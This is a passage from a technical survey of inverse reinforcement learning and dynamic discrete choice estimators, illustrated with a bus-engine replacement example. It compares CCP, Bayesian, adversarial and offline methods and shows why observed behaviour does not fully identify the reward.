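This method loses precision in realistic problems, which have far more states than weights. The record may contain only a few visits to many of the states, and errors in the frequencies estimated from those visits carry over into the coefficients of the logit model. The engine example does not show this loss because it has two frequencies and two weights, so every estimator that assumes this model gives the same answer.

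Aguirregabiria and Mira's nested pseudo-likelihood estimator (2002) reduces this problem by iterating. It estimates the weights from an initial policy, computes the softmax policy those weights imply, and uses that policy to estimate the weights again. If the observer of the engine starts with a bad policy, such as a coin flip in both states, the first round gives w_1 = −1.12 and w_2 = −1.88, already close. The softmax policy from this round reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, so the second round gives −1 and −2.

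Such a poor starting policy does little damage because, at the best policy, small changes in behaviour have no first-order effect on value. A modest error in the policy therefore causes a much smaller error in V. Rawat and Rust explain that, for the same reason, noise in the initial frequencies doesn't affect the pseudo-likelihood estimate in large samples. If the iterations converge, they reach the same estimate as the nested fixed point algorithm applied to the choice data. Rawat and Rust rank the iterated estimator as faster than the nested fixed point algorithm and equally precise, and the CCP estimator as faster still but less precise.

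These savings depend on a linear reward. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Oğuz and Bray, 2026) disputes the common belief that CCP estimators have no nested fixed point. The estimated policy's value is given by Ng and Russell's linear formula, V = (I − γP)^{-1} u_w, where P is the policy's transition matrix and the reward per period u_w now includes the entropy term. When u_w is linear in the weights, the observer can solve this system for each feature separately in advance. When u_w comes from a neural network, the observer must solve it again for every trial setting of the network's parameters.

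Their unnested fixed point estimator (UFXP) uses an identity to avoid this. For any list q of weights on the states,

q·V = λ·u_w, where λ = q + γP^T λ

If q describes where the demonstrator starts, λ is the discounted number of visits to each state, and the identity means that value equals visits times rewards. The equation for λ doesn't contain w, so the observer can solve it once and then evaluate q·V for any reward with little computation. But the log-odds equations, like the two for the engine, involve a different q for almost every state and action. Oğuz and Bray therefore form random weighted sums of these equations, each of which requires only one λ. They use slightly more sums than there are parameters and choose the parameters that minimise the squared errors of the sums.

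The estimates approach the true values as data accumulate, but random sums make them less precise than they could be. A two-step version, OUFXP, first estimates the best weighting and is asymptotically efficient, meaning that no comparable estimator is more precise in large samples. Oğuz and Bray report that their method cuts the time between the neural network's training steps from hours to seconds. Starting the search from 1,000 different points took 7.7 times as long as starting it from one. Multiple starts are useful because a neural network's objective can have many local optima.

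The method still has to list every state, and the number of systems to solve grows with the number of parameters. It also uses the observed log odds directly, and these are infinite if some action is never observed in some state, so sparse data need smoothing first.

| Estimator | What it solves | How often | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | Soft Bellman equation | For every trial reward | Full maximum likelihood |
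| CCP, linear reward | One linear system per feature, plus one | Once | Loses some to noisy frequencies |
| CCP, non-linear reward | Linear system for the value of the estimated policy | For every trial reward | Loses some to noisy frequencies |
| Nested pseudo-likelihood | Value of the current policy | Once per round, if the reward is linear | Same as nested fixed point on convergence |
| UFXP | Slightly more linear systems than parameters | Once | Loses some to random weighting |
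| OUFXP | The same kind of systems, with estimated best weights | In two steps | Asymptotically efficient |

The linear CCP estimator needs only a single system if the reward of one anchor action is known in every state. Other variants estimate the future counts directly from observed transitions and need no transition model.

### A distribution over rewards

All of these estimators return one set of weights. Economists attach standard errors to theirs, which describe the uncertainty well when there is plenty of data and the likelihood has a single clear peak. With a short record, very different rewards can fit almost equally well. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) assigns a probability to each possible reward instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior, a distribution over rewards that represents what the observer believed before seeing the data, and multiplies each reward's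 prior probability by the likelihood of the data under that reward. These products, rescaled to sum to one, form the posterior.

Suppose the observer knows that replacing the engine costs 2 and initially considers three possible running costs for a worn engine, 0.5, 1 and 2, equally likely. The owner kept a new engine 8 times out of 10 and a worn one 5 times out of 10. Under Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood with a noise scale of 1, the posterior probabilities of the three costs are 33%, 57% and 10%. The true cost of 1 is the most probable, but after twenty observations there is still a 43% probability that the cost is one of the other two, which would matter to someone deciding whether to offer the owner a maintenance contract.

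Their likelihood differs from the soft Bellman model only in applying the softmax formula to the ordinary Q, which comes from the Bellman equation with a maximum. The demonstrator therefore makes noisy choices now but values the future as if all later choices would be optimal. Under the true engine rewards, this demonstrator would keep a worn engine 44% of the time, compared with 52.5% in the soft model. An observer who applied this likelihood to unlimited data from the softmax owner would infer a running cost of 0.80 and a replacement cost of 2.20, when the true costs are 1 and 2.

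The number of available options also affects the two models differently. For example, three routes might have equal total reward, with one down the left road and two that share the right road before they split. Ramachandran and Amir's model gives the two roads equal probability, so the left route has a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. In the soft model, the split adds log 2 to the value of the right road, so each route has a probability of one third. Rawat and Rust call the first pattern label bias. Which model is right depends on whether demonstrators account for the noise in their own future choices. Either likelihood can be combined with a prior.

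Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's earlier margin algorithm corresponds to finding the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero. The algorithm's penalty λ Σ|r| is therefore equivalent to assuming that most rewards are zero or small.

Three candidate rewards are easy to list, but a reward with a separate number for every state is not. Bayesian IRL therefore samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo:

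1. Start from some reward and propose a small random change to it.
2. Solve the MDP for the proposed reward, and compute its prior probability times its likelihood.
3. If this product is higher than the current one, accept the proposal. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
4. Record the current reward and repeat.

Over a long run, the chain visits each region of rewards in proportion to its posterior probability. The second step takes the most computation because it requires solving a complete planning problem for every proposal, including the rejected ones. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) identify this as the main bottleneck in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Economists have reduced the computation in their own Bayesian estimators by updating the action values as the chain runs instead of solving for them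 completely each time. According to Rawat and Rust, sampling also lets economists simulate the hidden shocks, so they can drop the Gumbel distribution and allow shocks to persist from one period to the next.

### Sampling values instead of rewards

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the calculation is hard in only one direction. Finding Q from a reward means solving the Bellman equation, but finding the reward from Q takes one line:

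r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) max_{a'} Q(s',a')

For example, the optimal engine owner's Q-value is −7.83 for keeping a worn engine, and the highest Q-value in the worn state is −7.59. The reward for keeping a worn engine is therefore −7.83 + 0.9 × 7.59, or −1.

Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a list of Q-values and computes the corresponding reward with this formula. It then evaluates the prior at the reward and the likelihood at the Q-values. Equal volumes of Q-values don't correspond to equal volumes of rewards, so the prior needs a correction factor, the determinant of a matrix built from the transition model and the policy. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting this factor made no significant difference in practice.

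A smooth approximation to the maximum makes the whole calculation differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior to propose plausible samples far from the current one. The same reversal would work for the soft Bellman model, with the log expression for V in place of the maximum.

Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's original sampler, on small grids. They also ran PolicyWalk with the Hamiltonian sampler, which separates the benefit of better proposals from the benefit of working with Q-values. The table gives the seconds needed per effective sample, a measure that accounts for correlation between successive samples in a chain.

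| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian sampling | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is about 320 times as fast as the original. The better sampler contributes a factor of about 13, and working with Q-values contributes the remaining factor of 24. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the posteriors from ValueWalk and PolicyWalk, as expected if both sample correctly.

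On that grid, the demonstrator always headed for a corner where the episode ended. The true reward there was 10, but the posterior samples also included mildly negative values. If every other square is unpleasant, a demonstrator might go to the corner just to end the episode. The corner's reward was negative only in samples where the rewards elsewhere were negative too, a correlation that a single estimate would have hidden.

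Approximate methods can miss such structure. AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) fits a normal distribution to the rewards and keeps only a single estimate of Q. On the same grid, its posterior was much too narrow for some squares and assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle. Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was partly unfair because AVRIL doesn't use the transition model. A version that used the model corrected the estimate for the obstacle, which the demonstrator had never visited.

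Bajgar and colleagues also compared ValueWalk with AVRIL on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. A function with adjustable parameters represented Q, and neither method had a transition model. Both came close to the demonstrator's performance with 15 demonstrations, and ValueWalk did so with fewer. But it took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. Bajgar and colleagues suggest using ValueWalk partly as a reference, to check how closely faster approximations match the true posterior.

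*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches. Like AVRIL, it fits an approximate distribution instead of running a Markov chain, but it fits the distribution over optimal Q-values and derives the uncertainty about rewards from that distribution. This preserves the policy uncertainty that AVRIL discards. Methods that choose which demonstration to request next need that uncertainty to find situations where the observer can't yet predict the demonstrator.

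Brown and colleagues had earlier avoided planning by using comparisons between demonstrations. Their method, Bayesian REX, models the probability that one demonstration is better than another as a function of their total rewards. A proposed reward can then be evaluated by adding up rewards along each demonstration, without solving an MDP. After training a network to summarise the screen in a few features, they drew 100,000 posterior samples for Atari games in about five minutes on a laptop. The method needs rankings as well as demonstrations, and an engine owner's service record contains no rankings.

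A posterior over a single reward still assumes that all demonstrators share it. If a record pools several owners with different costs, the average may describe none of them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) sorts demonstrators into groups, each with its own reward, and infers the number of groups from the data. Its prior lets each demonstrator join an existing group, with larger groups more likely, or start a new one. The paper checks its implementation against known rewards on ObjectWorld, a standard grid benchmark. Evaluating the likelihood of a sample still requires planning, which remains a bottleneck.

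## Methods for large state spaces and unknown transitions

Planning for the engine takes little computation because the engine has only two states. A problem with ten state variables, each with twenty possible values, has about 10^13 states. Rawat and Rust note that one round of the Bellman equation generally takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of states. A likelihood method needs many rounds for every candidate reward. It also needs the transition model, and no service record is long enough to estimate 10^26 transition probabilities one by one.

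The first methods to avoid solving the MDP from scratch trained a policy alongside the reward. They had to train the policy by running it in the real environment or a simulator. Later methods need only the recorded transitions.

### Training a policy alongside the reward

Finn, Levine and Abbeel's *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) starts from the path model, in which the likelihood of a demonstration depends on the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible paths. There are too many paths to list, so the method estimates the sum from paths that a learned policy produces. It divides each path's exp(total reward) by the probability that the policy produces that path, which corrects for the policy producing some paths more often than others. The estimate is unreliable if the policy rarely takes the most rewarding paths, so the method keeps retraining the policy on the current reward.

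Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL, also 2016) needs no sum over paths. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner earns more reward for pairs that look like the demonstrator's. If training succeeds, the learner imitates well, but the final reward is not useful, because once the learner and demonstrator behave identically, the best classifier gives every pair a probability of 1/2 and a reward based on that output is constant.

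Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL, 2017) gives the classifier a particular form so that a reward survives:

D(s,a,s') = exp(f(s,a,s')) / (exp(f(s,a,s')) + π(a|s))

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here D is the probability that a transition came from the demonstrator, π is the learner's policy, g is the inferred reward and the h terms are potential shaping. At the end of training, f equals the log probability of the demonstrator's action, which under softmax choice with σ = 1 is Q(s,a) − V(s). If the true reward depends only on the state and each action has only one possible outcome, this difference equals r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). This has the same form as f, so g can match r while h matches V.

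By the recovery theorem, g then equals the true reward up to a constant. The theorem requires that transitions are deterministic, that the true reward and g depend only on the state, and that any two states are linked by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can follow from a common state. The chain is needed because matching f to the formula above only shows that h and V differ by the same amount at every state that can follow a given state. The chain extends this to the whole state space.

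The engine example violates the first two conditions because the replacement cost depends on the action and a new engine wears out at random. When the owner keeps a new engine, the best f is log 0.825 whether or not the engine wears out. This forces h(new) and h(worn) to be equal, although the true values differ by 1.00.

Fu, Luo and Levine used a simulated four-legged ant to test whether the reward transfers. They inferred a reward from an ant that ran forward, then shrank and disabled two of its legs so that it needed a different gait, and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The ant learned to move forward when the reward depended only on the state, but not when the reward could also depend on the action. Even with the state-only reward, it moved less well than an ant trained on the true reward.

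### Inverse soft Q-learning

Adversarial training alternates between two moving targets and can be unstable. Garg and colleagues removed one of them in *IQ-Learn* (2021) by reversing the Bellman equation, as ValueWalk later did for Bayesian inference. They train a function Q and define the reward it implies:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')], where V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a))

Any Q solves the soft Bellman equation for its own implied reward, so the observer doesn't have to plan. The maximum-entropy objective was the demonstrator's total reward minus the soft value of the starting state. Substituting the implied reward gives

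J(Q) = E[Σ_t γ^t (Q(s_t,a_t) − γV(s_{t+1}))] − V(s_0)

The observer can compute this from recorded transitions alone, and it is concave in Q. But the V terms combine, leaving

J(Q) = E[Σ_t γ^t (Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t))]

which is the discounted log probability of the recorded choices. Maximising it is behavioural cloning, the supervised prediction of actions from states. Adding 5 to both action values in the worn state would change the implied rewards and leave J exactly the same.

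Garg and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the implied reward, commonly its average square. For the engine, a very light penalty gives rewards of 0.19 for keeping a new engine, −1.19 for replacing it, −0.05 for keeping a worn one and 0.18 for replacing it. These rewards exactly reproduce how often the owner keeps new and worn engines (82.5% and 52.5% of the time). But if the probability of wearing out fell from 0.5 to 0.1, they predict that the share of worn engines the owner keeps would rise to 57%, whereas under the true rewards it would fall to 42%.

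This matters little to someone who only wants to imitate the demonstrator, but an observer who wants to recover the reward needs further information that determines V.

### The two-step estimator without a transition model

Economists usually supply that information by restricting the reward. With a linear reward, the CCP estimator only needs the discounted future count of each feature after each action. Write c(s,a) for the count of one feature φ when the demonstrator takes action a and then follows the observed policy. It satisfies

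c(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ E[c(s',a')]

For the engine's replacement feature, c is 2.84 after keeping a new engine, 2.99 after keeping a worn one and 3.69 after replacing either. Replacing therefore raises c by 0.85 for a new engine and 0.70 for a worn one, and these differences are the coefficients that the CCP estimator used earlier. Computing them in the usual way requires the transition model and one equation per state.

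Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, estimate c directly from the record. Their first method approximates it by a weighted sum of chosen basis functions, b(s,a)·ω, such as powers of the mileage. The temporal-difference (TD) error of a recorded transition is the amount by which the two sides of the equation disagree when the actual next state and action replace the expectation:

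δ = φ(s,a) + γ b(s',a')·ω − b(s,a)·ω

The method chooses ω so that the average of b(s,a)δ over the record is zero. Writing b for b(s,a) and b' for b(s',a'), this gives

ω = (average of b(b − γb')ᵀ)^{-1} (average of bφ)

The matrix has one row per basis function, regardless of the number of states. A second set of coefficients does the same for the entropy term, using estimated choice probabilities. The observer then fits the reward weights with a logit model as before.

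An earlier version of the paper, Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), shows that with a separate basis function for every state-action pair, the results are numerically identical to the standard CCP estimates. With fewer functions, the approximation error is at most 1/(1−γ) times the smallest error that any combination of them could achieve, which is ten times for the engine's discount factor.

Their second method, approximate value iteration, starts with a guess for c. It uses regression to predict φ(s,a) + γc(s',a') from the current state and action, makes the prediction its new guess, and repeats. The regression can be a random forest or a neural network, so the observer doesn't have to choose basis functions.

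When states are continuous, errors in c shrink more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the number of people observed, and they carry over into the reward weights. Adusumilli and Eckardt add a correction to the logit step that cancels the first-order effect of these errors. They also estimate c on one part of the data and the weights on the other, because the correction would vanish if both came from the same observations. Together, these steps restore the 1/√n convergence rate for the weights.

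In their simulations of firms entering a market, with seven unknown parameters and five continuous state variables, the methods' mean squared error was about a tenth of that of CCP estimators that divided the states into cells. The methods also matched or beat an alternative that works for fewer models, and the basis-function version was three times as fast. They are convenient for games between firms because the recorded next state already reflects what the rivals did, so the observer doesn't have to average over their possible actions.

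### GLADIUS and the variance term

The two-step estimator still needs a linear reward. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, drops this restriction and instead assumes an anchor action, whose reward the observer knows in every state. Its algorithm, GLADIUS, trains a neural network for Q, aiming for a softmax of Q that predicts the recorded choices and a Q that satisfies the Bellman equation for the anchor action. Matching the choices determines the differences in Q between actions in each state, and the Bellman equation determines V.

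The obvious way to pursue the second aim is to minimise the squared TD error on recorded anchor actions. But squaring introduces a bias:

E[(r + γV(s') − Q)²] = (r + γE[V(s')] − Q)² + γ² Var(V(s'))

The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error, which should be zero. The second is the variance of the next state's value, which comes from random transitions and doesn't shrink with more data. The network can reduce this variance by giving good and bad next states similar values, which biases its estimates. Adusumilli and Eckardt's basis-function method avoids this bias because the TD error enters its equations without being squared, so the randomness averages out.

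The bias can be large. Suppose the observer knows the engine's running costs and wants to infer the replacement cost from unlimited data. If Q is chosen to match the choice frequencies exactly and, subject to that, to minimise the squared TD error of keeping an engine, the estimated advantage of a new engine is 0.35, while the true value is 1.00. The inferred cost of replacing an engine is 1.18 if it is worn and 1.83 if it is new, while the true cost is 2 in both cases. There would be no bias if the observer knew the replacement cost instead and used replacement as the anchor, because replacement always leads to a new engine.

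GLADIUS removes the variance with a second network, ζ(s,a), which learns to predict V(s') from the current state and action. The best prediction is the expected value, and its mean squared error is exactly the unwanted variance. Each iteration has two steps:

1. Adjust ζ to reduce the average of (V(s') − ζ(s,a))².
2. Adjust Q to reduce the average of −log π_Q(a|s) plus, for anchor actions, (r + γV(s') − Q(s,a))² − γ²(V(s') − ζ(s,a))².

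At the end, the reward is Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a). When all transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the second network is unnecessary.

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated bus engine with 20 mileage levels. Running costs rose by 1 with each level, replacing the engine cost 5, and the discount factor γ was 0.95. Each trajectory covered 100 periods. The table shows the average percentage error in the inferred rewards, weighted by how often each state and action occurred.

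| Trajectories | Nested fixed point | GLADIUS | Inverse soft Q-learning | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 114.13 | 80.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 112.98 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 119.18 | 46.45 |

The errors of inverse soft Q-learning don't fall with a hundred times as much data, which is consistent with the method converging to a different reward. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because neither of the last two objectives uses the known reward of an anchor action.

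GLADIUS also beat the nested fixed point algorithm, which is more surprising because that algorithm had the exact transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the weighting, since most observations were at mileages 1 to 5, where GLADIUS was very accurate. At mileage 10, which never occurred in the data they tabulate, GLADIUS estimated the running cost at 9.36 instead of 10, while the nested fixed point algorithm was off by only 0.12.

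They then added irrelevant variables to the state without identifying them to the algorithm. The error grew from 1.24% with two extra variables to 11.35% with a hundred, which gave about 10^130 possible states. This shows that the network can learn to ignore irrelevant variables, but not how well GLADIUS would perform if all hundred variables affected the reward.

Kang and colleagues also argue that imitation is strictly easier than recovering a reward, because behavioural cloning has to meet only the first of the two aims. They report that cloning consistently did better on three standard control tasks, but their results are mixed. With one demonstration of landing a spacecraft, GLADIUS averaged 107% of the demonstrator's score and cloning averaged 103%. With seven demonstrations, cloning averaged 106% and GLADIUS 101%. Scores varied more between episodes than between the two methods, and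 every method scored 100% on the pole-balancing task.

The convergence proof for GLADIUS shows that its objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be zero only at a global minimum. The error in Q falls as N^(−1/2) in the number of observations and as T^(−1/4) in the number of gradient steps, so halving the optimisation part of the error can take sixteen times as many steps. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true Q and that its outputs at the observed points can be adjusted independently enough. The second assumption holds with high probability for sufficiently wide networks.

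Kang and colleagues criticise approximate value iteration for lacking such a guarantee. They cite results in which repeated fitting diverges even with unlimited data and a function class that contains the right answer. Adusumilli and Eckardt prove convergence rates for approximate value iteration, but only if the regression method is accurate enough, and the algorithm performed well in their simulations. Neither set of simulations shows how often divergence occurs in practice.

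Value estimates can also be far from the true values even when the Bellman error is small. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant C to every value changes the Bellman error by only (1−γ)C. This particular mistake is fairly harmless for inferring rewards, because it changes every inferred reward by the same (1−γ)C and doesn't affect the predicted choices.

### What the theory guarantees

The amount of data needed for a good estimate depends on whether the observer wants to imitate the demonstrator or to learn the reward, and recent theory treats these goals separately.

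Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cover both for maximum-entropy methods with linear rewards and a fixed number of periods. Their imitation result measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and the learner's. The excess of this divergence over the lowest that any reward in the class could achieve shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only as 1/√n, so using 100 times as many demonstrations divides the new bound by 100 and the older ones by only 10. But Foster and colleagues had already proved a 1/n rate for behavioural cloning in 2024, using a related measure of distance, so the new result doesn't show that inferring a reward is a faster way to imitate.

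They show that the squared error in the reward weights also falls as 1/n, so the error itself falls as 1/√n, the usual rate in statistics. They measure this error with the Hessian of the objective, so an error in a weight counts more if that weight strongly affects behaviour near the solution. If the observer gave the engine a third feature that was 1 for every action, its weight would have no effect on behaviour, and the guarantee would not limit the error in it.

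Neither result requires the demonstrator to visit every state or the linear reward to be correct. If the linear reward is incorrect, the estimate converges to the weights that best reproduce the behaviour, which may not describe what the demonstrator wants. Both results assume the learner has access to the MDP, so their rates don't apply directly to the offline estimators.

The same paper extends Gleave and Toyer's point that maximum entropy and maximum likelihood agree only approximately in a small data set. The agreement is exact when transitions are deterministic, but when they are random, the likelihood of the choices can be non-concave, while the entropy objective remains concave.

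Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward and allow it to be non-linear. They first estimate the policy by penalised maximum likelihood. The rewards that fit this policy differ only by potential shaping, so they select one with a least-squares criterion. They prove a high-probability bound on the policy error and show how it carries over to the selected reward. Their data are a single Markov chain, whose successive observations are dependent, as in the record of one engine. When the transitions are unknown, they compute the reward with a finite set of basis functions and a gradual updating scheme, and bound the error from each separately. The reward error is measured relative to the selected reward, and the data give no evidence that this is the demonstrator's own.

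Economists often want to estimate a particular quantity that depends on the reward, such as the benefit of a new policy, along with a confidence interval. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, points out that flexible machine-learning estimators provide no valid way to calculate that interval. Their debiased estimators provide valid intervals for a broad class of such quantities and are statistically efficient. Like Adusumilli and Eckardt's correction, they are meant to keep errors in a flexible first stage from distorting the final estimate.

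The observer can compute some of these quantities without settling on a reward. Potential shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy from a given starting state. Since log π differs from the true reward only by shaping, it is enough to compare two policies under the original transitions. With log π as the reward, the softmax owner's policy is worth −5.58 from a new engine and the optimal policy is worth −3.64. The gap of 1.94 equals the owner's loss under the true rewards. log π failed earlier, when engines lasted longer, because the transitions had changed.

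### What "model-free" still assumes

Offline estimators are often called model-free because they don't model the transition probabilities explicitly. They still use the recorded next states to infer what the demonstrator expected to happen, and this inference is correct only if the demonstrator's beliefs match the real transitions.

Suppose the owner has the same rewards as before but thinks a new engine wears out with probability 0.1, when the true probability is 0.5. An observer who knows the replacement cost and has unlimited data would infer the correct running cost for a worn engine, but would also infer a reward of 0.53 for keeping a new one, when the true reward is zero. The observer would mistake the owner's optimism about durability for a liking for new engines. An observer with an explicit transition model could at least replace the true probabilities with the owner's beliefs, if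 those were known.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* states that GLADIUS recovers rewards only for state-action pairs with support in the data, and a finite record may contain no example of a rare action. In the bus simulation, the tabulated record contained one observation of a running cost at mileage 8 and none at 9 or 10. If the replacement price rose, the manager would run engines to higher mileages, and predicting that response would depend on rewards that the network had to extrapolate.

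The kind of change also determines whether the observer needs a transition model. If only the reward changes, as with a subsidy, Kang and colleagues suggest adding the change to the inferred rewards and running ordinary offline reinforcement learning on the same recorded transitions. If the transitions change, the observer has to model them. Adusumilli and Eckardt also accept this, but point out that the new transitions often differ from the old ones anyway, so not having to estimate the old ones still saves work.

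## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about the reward

An observer with unlimited data, the right transition model and a demonstrator who chooses by softmax still can't work out the reward, because the choice probabilities give only the differences in Q between actions in the same state. For the engine, the observer gets two numbers, the log odds of 1.55 and 0.10, from which to infer the four numbers in the reward.

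### Potential shaping

With σ = 1, log π(a|s) is Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing Q as the immediate reward plus the discounted future value and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')|s,a]

The observer knows everything on the right side of the formula except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that V could be anything. If V is replaced with any list v of one number per state, the formula gives one reward, and a softmax demonstrator with that reward behaves exactly as before and has v as their value function. This can be checked by putting the reward into the soft Bellman equation. The action value r + γE[v] equals log π(a|s) + v(s), and because the probabilities sum to one, log Σ_a exp(log π(a|s) + v(s)) equals v(s). So v is the equation's only solution.

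If two rewards come from v and v', their difference is

r'(s,a) − r(s,a) = γE[h(s')|s,a] − h(s), where h = v − v'

With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the behaviour determines only n(k−1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknown. These n unknowns correspond to potential shaping, where the potential h has one value for each state. One of them is harmless, because a constant h adds the same amount to every reward.

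For the engine, let h be 0 for a new engine and 1 for a worn one.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a new engine | 0 | 0.45 |
| Replace a new engine | −2 | −2 |
| Keep a worn engine | −1 | −1.1 |
| Replace a worn engine | −2 | −3 |
| Worn engines kept, if new ones wear out with probability 0.5 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Worn engines kept, if new ones wear out with probability 0.1 | 42% | 33% |

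The shaping adds 0.9 to the owner's reward whenever the engine will be worn next period, then subtracts 1 in that next period, which is worth 0.9 today. A new engine that is kept becomes worn half the time, so the bonus for keeping it averages 0.45. An owner who keeps a worn engine loses 1 and receives another 0.9. The later subtraction always cancels the 0.9, so the shaping changes no decision.

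When engines last longer, the shaped reward still adds 0.45 for keeping a new engine, but the expected later deduction is now worth only 0.09. The remaining 0.36 acts as a reward for keeping new engines, so the predicted owner replaces worn ones too readily. In general, an observer who uses a shaped reward under a new transition model makes the same predictions as one who adds γ Σ_{s'} [p_old(s'|s,a) − p_new(s'|s,a)] h(s') to the true reward.

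This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 result that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every MDP because, as Cao and colleagues explain, the rewards in that result also depend on the next state. A bonus of γh(s') − h(s) depends on which state follows, so its average changes when the transitions change. A table with one reward per state and action contains only the bonus's average under the original transitions.

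### Predictions that do not depend on the choice of reward

If the transitions stay the same and the reward changes by a known amount, every reward in the set predicts the same behaviour, because the shaping terms by which they differ still cancel. Suppose the owner gets a subsidy of 0.5 for each replacement. The true reward and the shaped one both predict that the share of worn engines the owner keeps falls from 52.5% to 44%. Using log π(a|s) as the reward also gives 44%, even though it predicted no response to longer-lasting engines. The owner's gain from the subsidy, starting from a new engine, is 1.64 under all three rewards.

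The observer has to know the amount of the change, not just the percentage. Told only that replacement will cost 25% less, an observer would subtract 0.5 from the true cost in both states, but 0.75 from the shaped cost of replacing a worn engine. The predictions would then be 44% and 41%.

The record also doesn't determine how states compare, or even whether the owner would rather have a new engine than a worn one. The advantage of having a new engine is 1.00 under the true reward and 2.00 under the shaped one. With h(worn) = −2, it is −1.00, because that reward makes replacing a worn engine free.

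Policy makers often need predictions about changes that have never happened. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. Past data therefore provide little evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated the preferences of Danish car owners and simulated alternative taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. A tax is a known change in the reward, but it also changes second-hand prices, so the simulations must compute a new equilibrium.

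### Anchor actions

For a change in transitions, the observer needs information from outside the choices. One option is the known reward of an anchor action a₀, as in GLADIUS. The formula for the reward then becomes an equation for V:

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s')|s,a₀]

Each state gives one linear equation, and because γ is below 1, these equations always have exactly one solution for V. The original formula then gives the reward of every other action. This requires no further condition on the transition model.

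Suppose the observer knows that replacement has a reward of −2. The log probability of replacing is −1.743 for a new engine and −0.745 for a worn one, and replacement always leads to a new engine, so

V(new) = −2 + 1.743 + 0.9V(new), which gives −2.57

V(worn) = −2 + 0.745 + 0.9V(new), which gives −3.57

The log probability of keeping is −0.192 for a new engine and −0.644 for a worn one. The rewards for keeping are then

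r(new, keep) = −0.192 + V(new) − 0.45V(new) − 0.45V(worn) = 0

r(worn, keep) = −0.644 + V(worn) − 0.9V(worn) = −1

which are the true ones.

The observer doesn't need the exact level of the anchor's reward. Setting it to zero in every state, a common convention, would add 2 to every reward and change no prediction. Predictions go wrong when the observer treats the anchor's reward as constant but it actually differs between states. For example, an observer might assume that keeping an engine has zero reward whether the engine is new or worn, since the owner does nothing. The same calculation then gives a reward of +0.64 for replacing a worn engine and −1.18 for replacing a new one. These rewards fit the record perfectly, but if engines became more durable, the observer would predict that the share of worn engines the owner keeps would rise to 62%, when it would actually fall to 42%.

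*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general anchor, where the observer knows the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. Anchoring on a single action is a special case, and so is requiring the rewards in each state to sum to zero.

### Restrictions on the form of the reward

If the reward depends only on the state, shaping with a function h must add the same amount for every action in a given state, so E[h(s')|s,a] must also be the same for every action in that state. If only constant functions h satisfy this condition, behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. This happens exactly when the matrix formed by subtracting each other action's transition matrix from that of one fixed action, and stacking the differences, has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. AIRL's recovery theorem is an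 earlier result of this kind for deterministic transitions.

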